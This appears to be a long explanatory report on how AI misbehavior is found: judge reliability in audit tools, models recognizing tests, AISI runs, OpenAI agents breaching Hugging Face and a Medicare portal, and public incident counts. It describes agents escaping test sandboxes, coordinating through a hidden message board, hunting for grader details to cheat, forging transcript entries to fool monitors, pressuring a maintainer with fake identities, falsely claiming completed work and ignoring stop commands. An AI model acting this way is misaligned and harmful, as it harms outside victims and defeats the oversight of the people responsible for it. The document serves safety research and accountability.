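Anthropic's launch post for Petri reports how consistent the judges were, but not how well they agreed with people. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. In classical test theory, if a score's correlation with its own repeat is *r*, its correlation with any other measure can't exceed $\sqrt{r}$. This limits a judge's correlation with even a perfect human rater to about 0.87 to 0.92.

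The closest direct evidence comes from Bloom, a related tool that Anthropic built to measure one chosen behavior in depth. Staff scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judge models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, but GPT-5 reached only 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B only 0.23. An audit can therefore give quite different results with a different judge. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.73 and 0.93. The three judges that agreed best with Anthropic's staff were all Anthropic models, so labels from people outside the company might have produced a different ranking of the judges.

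*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's judgments on a different set of behavioral tests with those of 50 human raters. The model and the raters put 70% of scenarios in the same category (pass, borderline or fail), though they often gave different reasons.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) checked Petri's scoring of one quality, whether the target said it suspected a test. They annotated 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge scoring only that quality matched their annotations better than Petri's default judge, which scores every quality at once. They had no human check on the general score for "concerning" behavior, which they call unvalidated.

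Like OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports, these comparisons can't reveal subtle problems that people and the judge both miss. Researchers can check for such misses by planting problems in a model. Anthropic instructed models to show ten peculiar habits, such as flattery, and Bloom distinguished them from the ordinary model in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model had the habit too. But Bloom was given a description of each habit in advance.

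### Tests that models recognize

If models can tell a test from real use, they may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 and asked a separate copy of the same model whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each traditional kind of test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. A second check counted how often GPT-5.2 had said in its chain of thought that it was undergoing an alignment test:

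| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Awareness stated in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (coding ability) | 100% | 0% |

The middle column probably overstates what a model notices while it works, because the second copy could study the whole transcript and had only one question to answer. The last column probably understates it, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The second copy relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

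A scheming model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. A model that isn't scheming has no reason to do this, so it will mostly make the same mistakes whether or not it recognizes the test. The figures therefore don't show that red-teaming is useless for finding undisguised misbehavior. Ahlqvist and colleagues say that current models rarely appear to game these evaluations.

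The figures still suggest that the tests have poor coverage. If a model can identify almost every test by its format, the tests don't look much like what users send. Petri's simulated users, for example, asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as people in a collection of real chats, and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Tests that differ from real use may lack the conditions in which the misbehavior occurs, which would be a problem even if no model ever noticed a test.

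Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri's audits more realistic by having its auditor draft several versions of each action, while a copy of the target criticized the drafts and chose the most realistic one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to identify which of two transcripts came from real use, it wrongly picked the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%. Random guessing would give 50%.

The more realistic audits found more concerning behavior in three of the four models. In the ordinary audits, the simulated user tended to state a harmful aim, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the same harm was part of routine work, Sonnet went along more often, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't, and skipped approval steps during long tasks. This behavior does not require a plan to deceive, and the ordinary audits had mostly failed to provoke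 it.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, scored lower for concerning behavior in the realistic scenarios. Much of its misbehavior in the ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios gave it no occasion to take. Unrealistic tests can therefore exaggerate a problem as well as miss one. These comparisons use an unvalidated score, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size.

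Making an audit more realistic can also make its results harder to interpret. When Anthropic made opportunities for misbehavior less conspicuous in Petri 2.0, some target models failed to notice them. An audit that finds no misbehavior may therefore show only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

### The UK institute's runs on the live internet

Testers can avoid artificial surroundings by giving an agent access to the real internet, but then its mistakes can affect real people. AISI found this out in July 2026, while measuring how well models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination that isn't available to the public.

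In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong in this way, compared with one in 35 for Sol. The runs weren't independent, which makes the gap less conclusive. One agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained activity. The five other models had only 44 runs between them, so their combined rate could be as high as 7% even with no incidents.

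In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the agents did not break out of the isolated machines they ran on. According to Scientific American, AISI called the case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

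The agent deceived outsiders, but AISI does not describe it as hiding anything from AISI itself. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. If it thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real, though the danger to the maintainer would have been the same.

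AISI attributes the behavior mainly to the agents' persistence in pursuing a difficult goal. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into thinking it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. But other agents went too far even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI concluded that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new", but couldn't say how likely it would be in other settings.

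AISI was using these runs to measure hacking ability and had not set out to provoke this behavior. The behavior began on July 25, and AISI's security team spotted unusual network traffic on July 28. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, and is now adding live monitoring, tightening internet access and checking its older evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was one of two independent testers to disclose such incidents on August 4.

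### Where red-teaming works and where it doesn't

Red-teaming is most useful for finding rare and severe failures. Few users will give an agent a nearly impossible task along with open internet access and no filters, but a tester can do it 122 times in a few days. Repeated attempts also help. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave Petri's auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several versions of the conversation, the most concerning version of each audit scored higher on average than their realistic audits did, though it was also less realistic. Red-teaming can't rule out a rare failure with a trigger that nobody has imagined.

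Subtle failures are easier to find when the tester already suspects a specific one. Anthropic warns that Petri's judge may miss subtle misalignment while flagging harmless behavior. But a tester can check for a suspected tendency by comparing conversations that differ in one detail. For example, someone who suspects that an assistant leaves inconvenient results out of its summaries can give it pairs of papers that are identical except for whether the main finding holds up, then compare what it omits. Bloom's success with nine of ten planted habits suggests that automated auditors can do this kind of work well when given a specific behavior to look for.

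Slow-acting failures are much harder to catch. An audit can find early signs before release. In the realistic audits, both Claude models gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once, when they should have stood by their assessment. But those audits lasted at most 30 turns, and the simulated user had no real marriage or friendships for the advice to damage. An auditor could play the same user expressing regret six months later, but it would be inventing the regret. Finding out whether the advice did any harm still requires following real people.

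Expert-level work is difficult for both the auditor and the judge. If the target designs an experiment, the auditor has to invent believable results, and Anthropic says the auditor may struggle to simulate complex software or large calculations. The judge can catch a false report if the transcript contradicts it, for example when a model claims to have run a check that doesn't appear there. The judge is much less able to recognize that a model ran a poorly chosen check, because this takes the same expertise the user lacked. A model can therefore do well in its developer's published audits and still disappoint a researcher who examines its work closely.

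## AI agents that entered outside systems, and how long discovery took

In 2026, OpenAI took nine days to realize that its agents had attacked a company, and may have taken almost two months to find that another of its agents had entered an Australian government system. Break-ins should be among the easier kinds of misbehavior to discover, because they leave records with the agent's developer and usually with the victim, and recognizing that the agent shouldn't have been there doesn't take rare expertise.

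These cases give a rough measure of discovery lag, the time between a misbehavior and the responsible organization learning of it. The agents belonged to the developers, and at least two of the four incidents below happened during tests, so the lags are better evidence of how closely developers monitor their own research than of how closely they monitor products that customers use.

### Four incidents and their dates

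In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access happened on June 18, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

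Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that the government released in November. OpenAI had logged the incident by August 12, after reviewing its past records. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. Staff there saw the email the next day, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents got out of the test environment, found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and used them along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to reach internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, but it didn't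 know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

Two other cases have fewer firm dates. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

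The table gives five dates for each case, with a dash where one is missing:

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure | First outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 | Under way by October 6 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (victim), July 21 (OpenAI) | July 29 |
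| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | – | By September 7 | – |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | July 30 | – |

For Medicare, the discovery lag was at most 55 days, since OpenAI could have known before it made the log entry. It then waited at least another 29 days before telling Services Australia:

$$\underbrace{55}_{\text{June 18 to August 12}} + \underbrace{29}_{\text{August 12 to September 10}} = 84 \text{ days}$$

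The 84 days therefore measure how long the victim remained uninformed. At least about a third of that time passed after OpenAI knew. Better monitoring could have shortened the time before OpenAI knew, but the rest depended on OpenAI deciding to email the victim.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that decision to an Australian parliamentary committee, saying the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (White also covers the hearing in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to notify people even with partial information. He is probably right, because earlier notice would have let Services Australia start checking its own logs in August, a month sooner.

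OpenAI recognized the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began. For Anthropic, at least 91 days passed between the earliest breach and public disclosure, counting from the last day of April. Anthropic may have known about the breach for some of that time, so this interval doesn't measure how long discovery took.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which had developed the agents. It cut them off on July 13, about two days after they got in, while OpenAI took nine days to notice. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, from which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events.

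Even so, those records didn't show who the developer was. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its own investigation started with an alert on July 19 about agents tampering with OpenAI's internal systems. At first nobody linked this to Hugging Face.

The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The companies put this information together only because the agents had later attacked OpenAI as well. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to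 connect them to the attack on Hugging Face.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI noticed the breach first, by searching old records. It probably ran that search because of the Hugging Face incident, since it says it reviewed millions of past runs afterward. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the breach, even though Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". He agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. One agent opening files it shouldn't have is much harder to notice than hundreds of agents working through a weekend.

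OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki case before the press reported it to the public. None of the four cases shows a test partner noticing first, though the UK AI Security Institute detected its own agents' misbehavior in three days by monitoring network traffic.

### Warnings before the attack

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face understates OpenAI's delay, because some of its staff had seen the same sort of behavior weeks earlier. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The first request read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and answered them.

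Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

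The agents had become so active that the service crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weakness it had found, reported it to the software's maker and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were on the internet again early on July 8.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious, because on June 27 people had recognized that something unintended was happening and reported it, but the organization treated it as a contained technical problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed, and did not see why communication between agents mattered.

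The June decision is partly excusable. A tool that detects hacking will raise alerts during a test in which agents are supposed to hack, and responders who see such alerts regularly will get used to them. The responders needed to know whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or something else, and they couldn't tell that from a network alert alone.

These warnings also make the discovery lag hard to define. The lag was nine days if it starts at the attack. If it starts at the first disallowed internet access that OpenAI's team saw in May, the lag was close to zero counting one team's knowledge as the organization's, or about eight weeks if the organization learned only when it understood the danger on July 20. A company could honestly report any of these figures, so a useful one has to specify which event the lag starts from and whose knowledge counts as discovery, preferably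 that of someone with the authority to halt the run.

### What the stored records already showed

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

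Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were looking for a general way to cheat, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to find clues on Hugging Face about how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but didn't submit those answers because they wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they got them.

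The transcripts recorded all of this. The researchers reviewed about 1,300 of them, including the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI had found 1,196 with a simple text search for the message board's location. The agents were often frank in their reasoning. One reasoned that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

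Nor was the behavior rare. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and keeps the exact number confidential. Even if there were 100,000, the 1,200 on the message board would be 1.2% of them, and a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had a 97% chance of including at least one:

$$1-(1-0.012)^{300}\approx 0.97$$

But somebody has to read the sample far enough to reach the relevant passage. Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, and a single one could be longer than *War and Peace*. OpenAI had stored the evidence, but its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on these tests, so no person or program was examining it as it came in.

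The text search was simple only because investigators knew by then what to look for, and nobody could have searched for the July message board before July. A more general check, such as one for signs of live internet access in runs that weren't supposed to have any, could have worked much earlier. OpenAI had seen examples of such access in May.

OpenAI also found warning signs when it reviewed older training records. During one of the runs that produced the main model behind the attack, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended tools. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing its behavior, but it found a way to copy the program instead. The automatic grader, which had access to the result and might have caught the copying, scored it as a success, and the resulting reward encouraged the behavior.

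### Hidden from the scorer, mostly not from people

The agents tried to hide some of their behavior. They worked hard to fool the scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description.

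Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, all apparently small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors read some other record. A log is weaker evidence if the agent can edit it, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

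The agents also witnessed the activity, but none of them told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting somebody outside the group. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but didn't warn anyone. Giving agents an obvious way to report trouble would take little effort, though agents so eager to help their peers might not use it.

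### The cost and reliability of reading the logs

The outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, or roughly $300 per transcript. They used much of it to repeat analyses, so a single pass would cost less. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on a wider search, in which its models review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents.

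The AI readers also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another failed to make clear that the disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. An automated search for false transcript entries missed those of the agent that founded the main message board. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was one of the two models involved in the attack.

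OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is believable, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI tuned its searches for this behavior after it knew what had happened, and an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Staff received alerts on June 27 and July 5, and testing continued after both.

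OpenAI's new rules address that weakness more directly. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds. In September 2026, a flagged run continued for over two hours, which suggests that OpenAI still had work to do on this.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked when it could have known. Its agreement with the researchers covered what the agents did and why, but not its safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the researchers say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They didn't see the company's technical report before publication. The dates for the warnings in May, June and July therefore come only from OpenAI, although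 it probably wouldn't have included the June 27 decision if it were inventing a history to make itself look good.

### Why known lags are too short

A list of discovered incidents leaves out the ones nobody has discovered yet, which tend to take the longest to discover. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it can make discovery look much faster than it is.

Suppose that many incidents happen on the same day, and that discovery comes at a constant rate with a true average lag of $\mu$ days. If someone takes stock after $T$ days, the average lag among the incidents discovered so far will be

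$$E[L \mid L\le T] = \mu-\frac{T}{e^{T/\mu}-1}$$

If discovery takes 365 days on average and incidents are counted after 100 days, only 24% of them would have been discovered. The average lag for those incidents would be about 48 days, far below the true average.

The public record from 2026 has the same defect and is also skewed by publicity. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, but only a few of these cases have well-documented dates. A government department or a well-known company attracts reporters, while the owner of a small website may receive an email and say nothing. At the same hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites, and Anthropic said that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites, though both companies could report only what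 they had found by then.

### From break-ins to subtler failures

A break-in can stay hidden for 55 days, and a subtler failure would probably stay hidden longer in many cases. An intrusion has a definite time and victim, and investigators can match credentials or server names between two sets of records. If an AI research assistant leaves inconvenient results out of its summaries, there is no stolen credential to match, and the people harmed may never learn that an AI was involved.

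The lag also depends on who sees the behavior, so a mild failure seen by many users can be discovered sooner than a serious one recorded in a log that nobody reads. OpenAI recognized the flattering version of GPT-4o as a failure in about three days because millions of people were reading its output. By contrast, Services Australia never saw the hacking agent's transcript, and OpenAI had it but evidently wasn't looking for a break-in.

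The four cases therefore can't be used to estimate how long subtler failures take to discover, or even to set a firm minimum. Planting test cases, as GovAI recommends for simulated attacks, could produce an estimate, because each case has a known starting date and those still undiscovered when the trial ends are counted in the result.

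## Incident counts from public posts and legal duties to report

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, counts AI incidents that users describe in public posts, so its figures don't depend on what developers disclose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at CLTR searched the social network X and found 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York instead require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but both methods miss incidents that nobody notices.

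### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI and contained a word associated with scheming, such as "sabotage" or "bypass", or an expression of alarm, such as "holy crap". Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap AI model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. These were posts that might contain evidence of misbehavior, though the paper's abstract calls them "transcripts". Fewer than 1 in 200 contained such evidence.

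Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on how strong and credible its evidence was. A score of 5 meant the post clearly showed the AI going against someone's intentions or concealing something, and that an ordinary mistake was a less plausible explanation. A post about an agent that openly ignored an order could therefore score 5 even if the agent hadn't schemed.

Most of the 698 incidents were modest, with 516 scoring exactly 5 and only 30 scoring 7 or higher. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this.

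Several people often post about the same event, so the researchers had to merge duplicates among the 895 posts that scored 5 or more. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that involved the same product and action within 60 days. One event accounted for 112 posts. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, had deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. The software wrongly merged six unrelated cases in which Claude had deleted people's data, and the researchers separated those by hand.

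The count still includes some duplicates. The researchers split a group of five posts about Replit's coding agent into five incidents, although they described two of the posts as later reports of events already in the group and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. One of those events, the deletion of a company's live database, had made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but the researchers inspected only groups of three or more posts, so the pairs may contain similar mistakes.

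The scoring is harder to check. Two experts and Opus each rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Opus's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is a good result, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behavior they were looking for. In the full data, almost every post is irrelevant. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 would be false, and a test on 52 posts couldn't reveal an error rate that low.

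### A fivefold rise and its possible causes

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. These comparisons rule out some explanations. For example, if false positives were a constant share of the posts that passed the first screening, they would have grown only 1.7-fold, too little to account for most of the rise in incidents.

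Getting from recorded incidents to misbehavior takes two more quantities, which the posts don't reveal. The number of recorded incidents *I* depends on the amount of use *U*, the rate of misbehavior per use *m*, and the share *r* of that misbehavior that ends up in the data:

$$I = U \times m \times r$$

A 4.9-fold increase in *I* could mean that *m* rose 4.9-fold. But *I* would rise just as much with *m* unchanged if people used agents three times as much and each failure was 1.63 times as likely to end up in the data. The 1.7-fold baseline isn't enough to tell which happened, because it measures how much people talk about AI misbehavior, not how many of them have given an agent access to their files.

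Use of agents probably grew quickly. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and the researchers list several more agentic models released between then and March. Google's coding tool Antigravity misunderstood a request to "clear the cache" and deleted everything on a user's D: drive, including years of photographs. A chatbot that made the same mistake would only have given a useless answer. As people hand over more of their work to agents, failures do more damage and become easier to notice, even if the models behave no worse than before.

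Attention may also have raised the count. After more than a hundred posts about the deleted emails, other people with runaway agents had more reason to share their own screenshots. Merging duplicates removes repeated reports of a famous incident, but not reports of the lesser incidents that it encourages people to post.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues respond partly by controlling for the daily volume of both kinds of posts. Daily incidents grew by about 47% a month before this adjustment, and the adjusted figures imply growth of about 27% a month. The volume of discussion therefore seems to explain a good part of the rise, but not all of it.

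They acknowledge that more capable models, wider use, new reporting habits or a greater tendency to misbehave could each have contributed to the increase. To measure the tendency to misbehave, they say, they would need to know how often models had the opportunity to misbehave but didn't, which can't be determined from public posts.

### The counts since March

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the observatory's August figures, lists 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, CLTR recorded 11.3 incidents a day over the 30 days to August 7, just above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

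July's total was nearly double June's, but its daily average of 9.9 was close to the 10.0 in the final month of the original study. If the observatory's method hasn't changed much, the count fell by about half between early spring and June and then recovered. Agents were probably in wider use in June than in March, so either they misbehaved less often per task or a smaller share of their misbehavior was reported on X.

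The July increase coincided with news of the attack on Hugging Face, which became public on July 16. People who had just read about rogue agents may have looked at their own agents more suspiciously. Daily counts would help test this. If publicity was the main cause, the counts should jump in the second half of July, while wider use of agents would more likely raise them gradually.

### Who posts, and what they can see

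A post on X replaces the complaint to the developer in the four steps from event to recognition. The user still has to see the misbehavior, recognize it, and then post evidence of it in words that match CLTR's search terms. The listed basic terms are all in English.

Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. They are well placed to notice a deleted database, though confidentiality rules prevent many of them from sharing transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their data to underrepresent consumer chatbots and uses in healthcare, education and government, where people may also be less likely to recognize that something is wrong.

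OpenAI's own measurements suggest that these posts show only a small part of the problem. If 500 million users each received one reply a week, they would get more than a million lies a week about the model's use of tools, at the rate OpenAI's graders found for GPT-5.4. The CLTR study treats pretending to run a command as covert behavior, yet found only 319 incidents of all kinds, across all developers, in its busiest month. Many of the lies would probably have scored below 5, but most users presumably never knew about them.

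The study found no clear case of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's chain of thought doesn't match how the model reached its answer. The researchers suggest such mismatches may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment.

The scoring instructions exclude other cases by having Opus treat posts as unreliable if the user seems paranoid or is role-playing with the AI about consciousness. This sensibly keeps out a lot of fantasy, but it could also exclude some of the most harmful conversations, because someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed will probably seem paranoid in the post.

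These biases also make incident counts an unreliable way to rank developers. If most programmers on X used one company's agent, that company could have the most reported incidents even if its model behaved best.

Public posts are much better evidence that a behavior exists outside the laboratory than of how common it is. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Researchers can't use such reports to measure how common a side effect is, but they can use them to decide what to investigate. One user reported that Gemini, in a mode that allowed it only to write plans, started a second agent with permission to change files. A tester could recreate that situation and measure how often Gemini does this.

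### Databases built from news reports

The older incident databases depend on different people, mostly journalists. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, added 148 entries from May through July. The observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone, although it covers a much narrower range of behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found during their study.

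The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that uses software to extract incidents from news articles. It lists about 18,712 incidents and hazards, including a case of students using smart glasses to cheat on an American college entrance exam. When journalists covered the observatory's July figures, which included more than 300 incidents, the monitor recorded the story as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

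According to the monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for the growing coverage of AI, but it is weak evidence of how AI systems behave. If reporters wrote twice as many articles about AI companies' finances, the share would fall even if agents were deleting more files.

### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Developers of the general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. New York's RAISE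 Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to resemble SB 53 more closely, takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
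| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | The developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
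| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe one occurred |

California's definition leaves out most of the incidents that users post. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a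 materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under California's definition, short of injury or disaster, a developer has to report a model's misbehavior only if the model tried to hide it. An agent that openly deletes a customer's database therefore isn't covered. Neither, apparently, are three break-ins by Google's Gemini during a security test in May 2026. Gemini guessed a password at one company and found credentials for the other two in a public repository, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The narrow definition does spare the state from thousands of trivial reports.

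The European code is broader here, because a serious cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is hurt. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider even the Act's limits of 2 to 15 days too long for an emergency, when authorities may need information within hours or minutes.

### Deadlines that start with knowledge

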